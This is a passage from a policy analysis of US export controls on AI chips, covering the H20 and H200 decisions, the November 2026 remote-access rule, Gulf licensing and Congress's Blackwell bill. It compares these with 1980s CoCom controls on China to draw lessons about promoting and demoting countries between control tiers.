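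On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published guidance rejecting that argument. It said the headquarters test was older than the Diffusion Rule and still applied. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified requirements in place since 2023. That is a fair reading of the policy's history, but companies had worked for a year from regulations whose text did not show which parts were still in force.

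### The H20 and the H200

Sales of particular Nvidia chips to China meanwhile changed several times, often before the government published anything.

| Date | Change | Form | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a license to sell the H20 to China | Notice to the company | The chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
| July 2025 | The government tells Nvidia it will grant H20 licenses | Private assurance | Trade talks over rare earths, and keeping Chinese developers on American technology |
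| August 2025 | Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to give the government 15 percent of revenue from certain sales to China | Political agreement | A payment in return for licenses |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government | Presidential announcement | American jobs and continued national security |
| January 2026 | Officials consider H200 sales case by case | Published rule | The national security benefits of American leadership in AI |

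The April 2025 notice cost Nvidia more than many published rules have. The company expected to write off $5.5 billion in inventory and commitments. It had designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits, but the notice restricted the chip based on its memory and connection speeds, which those limits did not cover.

The revenue agreement raised a legal question, because American export law forbids charging fees for licenses. In late August 2025, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. Looser controls also brought in few sales. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in November Nvidia said that large orders had never arrived.

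The H200 was a much bigger concession, with a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. AMD's MI325X is just under the first limit, at about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed both, so the presumption of denial still applies to them. Officials seem to have chosen the limits to admit particular products.

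Exporters must also meet a long list of conditions, several of which protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. Shipments of a chip such as the H200 to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to American customers.

The sale must also comply with the controls on military users, and the Chinese buyer must screen its customers to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States.

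The easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for a data center it owns in Malaysia, officials will presumptively refuse the license, so on paper the company can get the chips more easily at home. This makes sense if Washington wants to inspect the chips and collect its share, though it is odd if the main worry is where the computing happens. The day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. Chips from Taiwan incur the tariff when they pass through the United States for testing, so the tariff probably gave the government a way to collect its share without charging for the license.

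The Bureau expected only about 100 extra applications a year, but each one can cover a large number of chips. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes documents showing that the administration approved huge sales to Chinese companies. By then, Commerce had also restricted seven Asian firms, and federal investigators were looking into whether chips had been illegally rerouted.

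### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company could use chips it did not own by renting time on them in a data center in another country and sending its work over the internet. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that this was allowed because the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. The Bureau confirmed this in 2014.

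The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a Remote Access Security Act to close the gap in controls on remote access to chips, according to the data-center company Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The administration then issued a rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. The stated aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

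Most of the new control still works by restricting hardware exports. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H200s, to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit applies to a single data center or to several that are linked to work as one. Officials decide applications case by case. The control exempts systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media, because the Bureau considers these systems less dangerous.

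Suppose a Malaysian operator has 1,000 H200s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese AI company. It is under the limit. If it later rents out 800, it needs a license, even though the chips arrived years earlier and have not moved. Renting 400 at each of two linked sites would also put it over the limit.

The limit is low compared with what leading developers use. 760 H200s running for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit numbers would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began at 10^26, over 40 times as much. A Chinese company could still rent smaller numbers of chips from several unlinked data centers, but training one large model that way would be hard because the chips need fast connections to each other.

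Data centers that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal significant but contestable. Operators can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014, under which renting out computing power was not an export.

The rule also now requires licenses to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Singapore is included even though it belongs to group A:6, and membership in that group had exempted other countries from the chip controls. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt in all five countries, provided the exporter reports the sale. Like the Diffusion Rule, the new rule leaves American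 companies freer than local ones to build data centers there.

One company behind these worries is Megaspeed International, a data-center firm with an office in Singapore, which is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). The Singapore government replied that the country was a trusted business hub and did not condone companies using their Singapore links to evade other countries' laws. The government was also discussing the new measure with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

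The commerce secretary can add more countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The Bureau also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in the same document. The new rule lacks the Diffusion Rule's quotas, so it has nothing like that rule's worldwide system.

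### Negotiated access for the Gulf

Washington's restrictions on chip sales to the Gulf also began with a notice to a company. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that it needed licenses to sell its A100 and H100 chips to certain customers, including some in the Middle East. The rule published in October 2023 then covered the Gulf monarchies as members of country group D:4. American officials worried that chips or computing power would reach China, partly because G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, had Chinese ties. G42 promised to remove Chinese equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under security commitments worked out with the American and Emirati governments.

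The Diffusion Rule would have put the Gulf monarchies in Tier 2. Trump instead negotiated with them directly and visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in the week his administration abandoned the rule. The Emirates and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates also promised to invest in the United States and to do more to prevent chips from being diverted. The administration said it wanted other countries to build their AI on American technology.

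Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, including 100,000 for G42. The Diffusion Rule's general cap for the whole country was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s over three years.

The first large approvals for Gulf companies were smaller and took six months. In November 2025, during a visit by the Saudi crown prince, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. It attached security and reporting conditions and said the approvals would promote American leadership in AI. Each company's allowance still exceeded the old cap of 790 million TPP for its entire country. That cap equals 35,000 chips of about 22,600 TPP each, and a GB300 has far more than that.

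The Gulf states remain in the licensing system despite the political agreements. Morrison Foerster says the November 2026 rule restored the license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include the Gulf monarchies. The exemption for American companies covers only the five newly added countries. Microsoft therefore appears to need a license to send chips to its own data center in Abu Dhabi but not to one in Malaysia. The Gulf states have obtained large approvals, but these depend on licenses that the U.S. government can attach conditions to or decline to extend.

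### Congress and the newest chips

In early December 2026, the administration still decided whether China could buy Blackwell chips. It would refuse these sales by default, but it could change that policy without Congress, as it had for the H200. In September, Senate Democrats publicly pressed Trump over the controls while he was meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

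Members of both parties have tried to write stricter limits into the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July to add three export measures aimed at China. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

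The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. At first it would change little, since the Bureau already presumes it will deny licences for those chips. It would mainly stop the president from allowing the sales by announcement or a new rule. The bill was not yet law on 4 December, and Washington was still considering H200 sales to China case by case.

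## What the 1980s imply for tiered chip rules

A vote on Blackwell sales to China, a large approval for a Gulf company and a new license requirement for Singapore are all decisions about how much access a destination should have. Washington made similar decisions about China in 1980, 1983 and 1989. That history is evidence of what happens after officials move a country to a higher or lower tier, though it doesn't show which countries should get AI chips.

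### What scholars conclude from CoCom

Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, make the fullest comparison between CoCom and the current controls on China, and they are pessimistic. They argue that controls that begin narrowly tend to spread, because civilian and military technology are hard to separate, presidents use controls to punish bad behavior, and members of Congress attack any gap they find. As controls widen, they become harder to enforce and allies become less willing to help.

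Lind and Mastanduno also doubt that CoCom kept much Western technology from the Soviet Union. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that the Soviet Union had obtained about 75 percent of its militarily significant Western technology through its intelligence services. The Pentagon estimated that the American lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union stayed behind mostly because its planned economy could not absorb the technology it acquired. Chinese firms are much better at absorbing foreign technology.

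Others judge CoCom more favorably. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that it worked, and Marks, in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, says export controls played a critical role in the West's victory. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a control can slow a rival without stopping it. Kline and Hwang (2021), in *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*, reviewed decades of writing on the subject and described export controls as a delaying measure.

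Marks wants the United States to organize a new CoCom with effective enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because it would force countries to choose between Washington and Beijing, and some, such as South Korea, might decline to join. Lind and Mastanduno have the stronger case, because trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 percent of the CoCom countries' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Marks concedes that China's place in the world economy makes the problem far more complex.

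These works are mainly about denying technology to a rival. In the 1980s, China was a controlled country that Washington chose to promote, so its case is relevant to the narrower question of how to move a country between tiers. The five inferences in the table are about that question, and none comes directly from these scholars.

| Inference | Closest published conclusion |
|---|---|
| A better tier means little if exceptions and queues remain | None in these works |
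| Fixed limits and limits tied to the newest technology drift apart | Kline and Hwang say that officials must update controls as technology changes |
| A tier granted to balance a rival loses its basis when the rivalry changes | Lind and Mastanduno warn against using controls for wider foreign policy aims |
| Demotion stops future sales more easily than it recovers past ones | None in these works |
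| Promotion without allied agreement creates delay or undercutting | Lind and Mastanduno and Kline and Hwang say that controls need allied coordination |

### What has changed since the 1980s

The United States promoted China to strengthen it against the Soviet Union, a more dangerous rival, but China is now the main rival. Apart from the H200 decision, the countries that now move between tiers are mostly third parties such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia. American officials judge these countries largely by how much computing power might pass through them to Chinese companies, whereas in 1983 a promise not to pass technology on was only one condition of China's promotion.

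Supply is also more concentrated now. In the 1980s, Japanese and European firms could match most of the controlled products that Americans sold to China. Very few companies can design or manufacture the best AI chips, and almost all chipmaking depends on some American tools or software. Washington can therefore block many foreign sales without asking an ally to do so, though Huawei's chips give Chinese buyers a partial alternative.

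The third difference is speed. A machine tool bought in 1985 might still have been useful in 2000, but a leading AI chip falls behind within a few years. A mistaken sale therefore matters for less time, and a buyer who loses access falls behind sooner. Buyers also benefit sooner. The Joint Chiefs expected China to need about a decade to turn its imports into weapons and military training, while an AI company can start training models as soon as its data center is running.

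### A better tier with the old queue

Moving to group V changed little for the goods China most wanted, and three years later the harder cases still took more than 200 days on average. Zhao Ziyang had feared this outcome, a small "P" within a big "V".

Singapore is in a similar position, since its place in group A:6 no longer spares its own companies the license requirement for advanced chips.

The United States now reviews H200 sales to Chinese buyers case by case instead of presuming it will deny them, but it has added new requirements. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), the laboratory that tests each shipment must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. The buyer's facility must also limit its own customers' use of the chips, including for training models.

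Delay reduces the value of chips more than it did for most goods of the 1980s. If the best chips double in performance every two years, a chip that arrives 200 days late has lost about 17 percent of its performance relative to the newest model. But license applications for chips are few and large. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the H200 rule to add about 100 a year, whereas CoCom had to review 3,200 sales to China in 1984. A small staff could process 100 applications quickly if the agencies agreed.

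A defender of China's 1983 promotion to group V could reply that the higher status led to greater access later. The promotion shifted the burden of proof to officials who opposed a sale, and approvals soon rose. It also gave Washington a reason to press its allies for the 1985 agreement, which took many Chinese cases out of CoCom's queue.

That is a good objection, so a promotion that keeps the old procedures can still be worth having. But China had to wait two years for the allied agreement, and by value, most of the computer sales that officials approved in 1985 never took place. A government offered a better chip tier would learn more from the expected waiting time and the license conditions than from the tier's name.

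### Limits that drift apart

Under the two-times rule, China fell further behind the West each year, while the 75 percent benchmark would have let it buy increasingly powerful technology indefinitely. Limits on AI chips involve the same choice.

The H200 rule uses a fixed limit of 21,000 TPP. If the newest chip were rated at 42,000 when the rule took effect, and performance doubled every two years, the limit would fall from half the newest chip's rating to an eighth in four years. A limit always set at half the newest chip's rating would instead rise to 84,000 over the same period, and Chinese buyers could import chips four times as powerful as at the start.

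The rule is also fixed in that it covers only chips already on sale in the United States when it was published on 15 January 2026. A slower chip that Nvidia designs for China in 2027 would apparently not qualify, even if it met both technical limits. This resembles one of Commerce's options in 1983, which would have let China buy whatever was commonly available in CoCom countries in 1979. The cutoff date has an advantage over an ordinary technical limit because companies cannot qualify by designing a new chip just under the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20.

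Even the quantity limit may stop rising. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what American customers have received. If American customers had received a million H200s and then switched to newer chips, the limit for H200s would stay at 500,000, assuming officials count all past shipments.

A limit on each chip may matter less than this implies, because buyers can combine weaker chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that the officials who wrote the first controls, in 2022, underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of less capable chips. An expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno estimated that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. After four years in the invented example, a buyer would need at least eight permitted chips to match one of the newest. The drift would raise the buyer's costs for hardware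 and electricity without putting any particular model out of reach. It would become a firm barrier only if officials also limited the number of chips.

Officials can also revise a fixed limit, as they did in 2023. But agencies find this slow, as Commerce and Defense did with the two-times rule. Analyst Gregory Allen, whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, thought the American government had shown it could update its chip rules about once a year.

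Which limit is better depends on what officials want to prevent. If they mainly want the United States to stay ahead, a limit that rises with the newest chips makes sense, because it preserves the gap. If they fear a particular capability, such as a model that could help design weapons, a rising limit would eventually let the buyer reach it. It was never clear which of these dangers the two-times rule was meant to prevent.

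### When the rivalry changes

The case for favoring China rested on its value as a counterweight to Moscow. Once the Soviet threat faded, Washington had little strategic reason to resume the loosening of controls that the 1989 crackdown had stopped.

No current chip tier depends so heavily on one rivalry, though the Gulf approvals come closest. The Trump administration wanted other countries to build their AI on American technology, and G42 had promised to remove its Chinese equipment. If Chinese suppliers stopped being serious competitors in the Gulf, or Washington and Beijing settled their differences, American officials would have less reason to grant such approvals. India, which was in the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule, would be a purer case if a future administration promoted it as a counterweight to China. An American understanding with Beijing would then weaken the argument for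 India's new status, whatever India had done.

China's own history is the best evidence that a tier may survive a change in the rivalry that first justified it. China stayed in group V until CoCom ended in 1994, years after the original argument for putting it there had lost its force. By then American firms had business in China to protect, as Bush's satellite waivers showed. A chip tier could survive in the same way, because data centers and investment pledges give people a reason to defend it.

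Officials could prepare for this by writing down why they promote a country and reviewing the promotion when the reason no longer holds. The Reagan administration's papers contain something close to this. Clark expected that there would be warning of any Chinese attempt to build up dangerous military power, and that it would prompt a review. But that review depended on China's behavior, and nobody seems to have planned for the Soviet Union to stop being the threat.

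The hardest case is a country that is given looser controls to counter one rival and later becomes a rival itself. China did, although the available evidence does not show that the licenses of the 1980s contributed much to this. Chips could help a country more quickly than those licenses did, because its companies would not need years to learn how to use them.

### What a demoted country keeps

In 1983 the working group was confident that the United States could tighten controls on China later. After June 1989 Washington refused new licenses for China's army and police, but this did not affect the equipment that American firms had already delivered.

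A simple calculation shows the same problem for chips. Suppose a country buys 100,000 identical chips at the start of each year for three years. At the end of the third year, Washington demotes it and stops all sales. For simplicity, each chip is assumed to run for exactly five years. The last column shows a country that rented the same number of chips in foreign data centers and lost access on the day it was demoted.

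| Year | Owned chips in service after demotion | Owned chips if sales had continued | Rented chips after demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 4 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| 6 | 200,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| 7 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 500,000 | 0 |

The number of chips the country has in service stays the same for two years after the demotion and starts to fall in year 6. Without the demotion, the country would have had 100,000 more chips in year 4 and 200,000 more in year 5.

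The country gets 600,000 chip-years of use (one chip-year is one chip running for one year) before the demotion and 900,000 after it. So 60 percent of the chips' lifetime use comes after Washington has decided that the country should not have them.

A renter loses almost everything at once. The November 2026 rule gives data centers 90 days to get a license. If a renter had the same 90 days to wind down, it would get about 74,000 more chip-years, less than a tenth of what the owner gets.

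Renting has its own weaknesses as a control. A customer that loses access keeps any model it has already trained. The operator also has to comply, and a local company in a country that disagrees with Washington may not. And the American rule covers rented computing mainly through the chips that operators import. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill, which the House passed in January 2026, would expand the Commerce Department's power to regulate remote access itself.

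The chips an owner keeps lose value as they age. If performance doubles every two years, a chip bought at the start of year 3 does a quarter of the work of a new one by year 7, so the 100,000 chips then left would do the work of 25,000 new ones. This helps if Washington cares about the country's relative position, but it helps less if better software makes old chips more useful. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that experts compared with leading American ones, although it had trained the model on far fewer and less advanced chips.

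The best argument against this inference is that Washington may be able to control chips after they are sold. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule applies when a data center changes how it uses its chips, even if the current holder took no part in the original sale. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act was moving through Congress in April 2026. The bill is meant to stop companies from diverting chips to adversaries and would require checks on where chips are. A specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* believes such checks could make smuggling negligible, and says Nvidia has reportedly built the technology.

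These measures would make it much easier to find a chip that had left Malaysia for China. They would do less about a demoted country that kept its chips at home and used them as before, because confirming the location of 300,000 chips does not disable them. Sellers could withhold repairs and software updates, as Washington has asked the Dutch firm ASML to do with its chipmaking machines in China, but the chips might run for a long time without them. A feature that let the seller disable a chip remotely would make owning one more like renting it, and would give every foreign buyer a reason to look for another supplier.

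Officials who are unsure about a country could therefore let it rent chips before buying them, or approve purchases in stages. In the example, a limit of 50,000 chips a year would have halved the computing left after demotion, to 450,000 chip-years. The Reagan administration similarly leased some powerful seismic computers to China instead of selling them.

### Moving ahead of the allies

Washington promoted China in 1983 before the allies had agreed to speed up their own reviews, and approved sales then piled up in Paris.

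Undercutting is harder to document in sales to China, but one Soviet case is well known. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba at first turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment in violation of CoCom's rules. The French government claimed, among other excuses, that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits. Meanwhile, Washington had asked for more exceptions for its own exporters, and other members had followed.

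Washington can now move a country to a less restricted tier without a committee's consent. When it approved chips for G42 and Humain, no ally could hold up the shipments, as a CoCom member could have in 1983. So the inference about delay mostly does not hold for chips.

Undercutting is still possible in a different form. The United States wants the Netherlands and Japan to withhold machines that would help China make its own chips. If Nvidia can sell H200s to Chinese customers, Dutch and Japanese firms can reasonably ask why they should lose business there. This risk is inferred from the Toshiba case, as there is no direct evidence that the H200 decision has led an allied government to loosen its controls. The risk arises because chip design, manufacturing and equipment are spread across several countries, as Park (2026) points out in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*.

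Washington is better placed to force its allies to comply than it was in the 1980s, because almost all advanced chips depend on American technology. Before the chip controls, Cheng (2010) warned in *Export Controls and the Hard Case of China* that controls Washington imposed alone would cost American firms sales while China bought the same technology elsewhere. But China still has few other sources for the best AI chips.

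But compulsion can provoke resistance from allies. In the early 1980s the United States tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments told the firms to ignore the order. Foreign companies can also redesign their products to avoid American parts. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where American firms' share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005 under such restrictions.

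Timing also matters when governments tighten controls. When the United States announced chip controls before its partners did, Chinese firms used the interval to stockpile chips and chipmaking machines. Moving a country to a more restricted tier before allies agree may therefore increase sales to it for a few months.

Southeast Asia shows how a host government's consent affects enforcement. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the November 2026 rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Washington can still refuse to license chips for those investors, but it would need Malaysia's help to inspect data centers that already have the chips, and Malaysia has Chinese investment to protect. The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) describes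 Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam as caught between American export controls and their dependence on Chinese money.

### Published criteria or official discretion

How officials decide to move a country between tiers can make most of these problems easier or harder. They can publish criteria, such as reliable customs inspections and a record of keeping track of imported chips, and promote any country that meets them, or they can decide case by case.

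Governments and companies can plan around published criteria. A government that knows it will get more chips once it inspects its data centers has a reason to start inspecting. The Diffusion Rule created such an incentive by offering to double some national caps. Published criteria also make it harder for officials to sell access or trade it for an unrelated concession. Lind and Mastanduno think Washington weakened the security case for its controls in 2025, when it restricted exports of the H20 chip and then allowed them again, reportedly in return for Chinese minerals.

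Unpredictable decisions can do harm even when each one is defensible. Companies complained in the 1970s and 1980s about "light switch" diplomacy, in which Washington turned trade with Moscow on and off. The Institute for Security and Technology memo *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) makes a similar complaint about January 2026, when the administration opened a path for H200 sales to China while Congress moved to restrict remote access to the same kind of computing power. It finds that the two moves together sent mixed signals about what the United States wanted.

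The first argument for discretion is that published rules can be evaded. Companies designed chips to fit just under the published limits, and CSIS notes that makers could also understate a chip's connection speed or let customers adjust it after the sale. Countries could game the criteria for a tier in the same way. If Washington promoted any country that could locate 98 percent of its chips in an annual audit, a country could pass with every chip in place while its data centers rented most of them to Chinese companies.

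Officials may also know things they cannot publish. If intelligence shows that a ministry is helping smugglers, officials need to act before the next audit, because shell companies can appear within days. Discretion also lets officials weigh benefits that no formula captures, as Keyworth did when he supported the sale of the HYSHARE computer to China. And if promotion were automatic, Washington would have to promote a country that met every technical test, even while its relations with the United States were collapsing.

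The 1980s show a risk in each approach. The two-times rule set a clear numerical threshold, but reviewers could get around it by citing the special mission areas. Section 902, the sanctions law of 1990, listed reforms for China to make, but Bush's national-interest waivers gave Beijing little reason to make them.

Published criteria seem better than discretion for promoting countries, because promotion is rarely urgent and, as the example shows, hard to reverse. Officials could still refuse a country that qualified if they gave a reason. Demotion needs more discretion because diversion can happen quickly. The November 2026 rule already lets the commerce secretary add countries to the license requirement after consulting one other official. An emergency demotion could lapse after perhaps six months unless the government published its grounds and told the country what it had to do to regain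 its tier.
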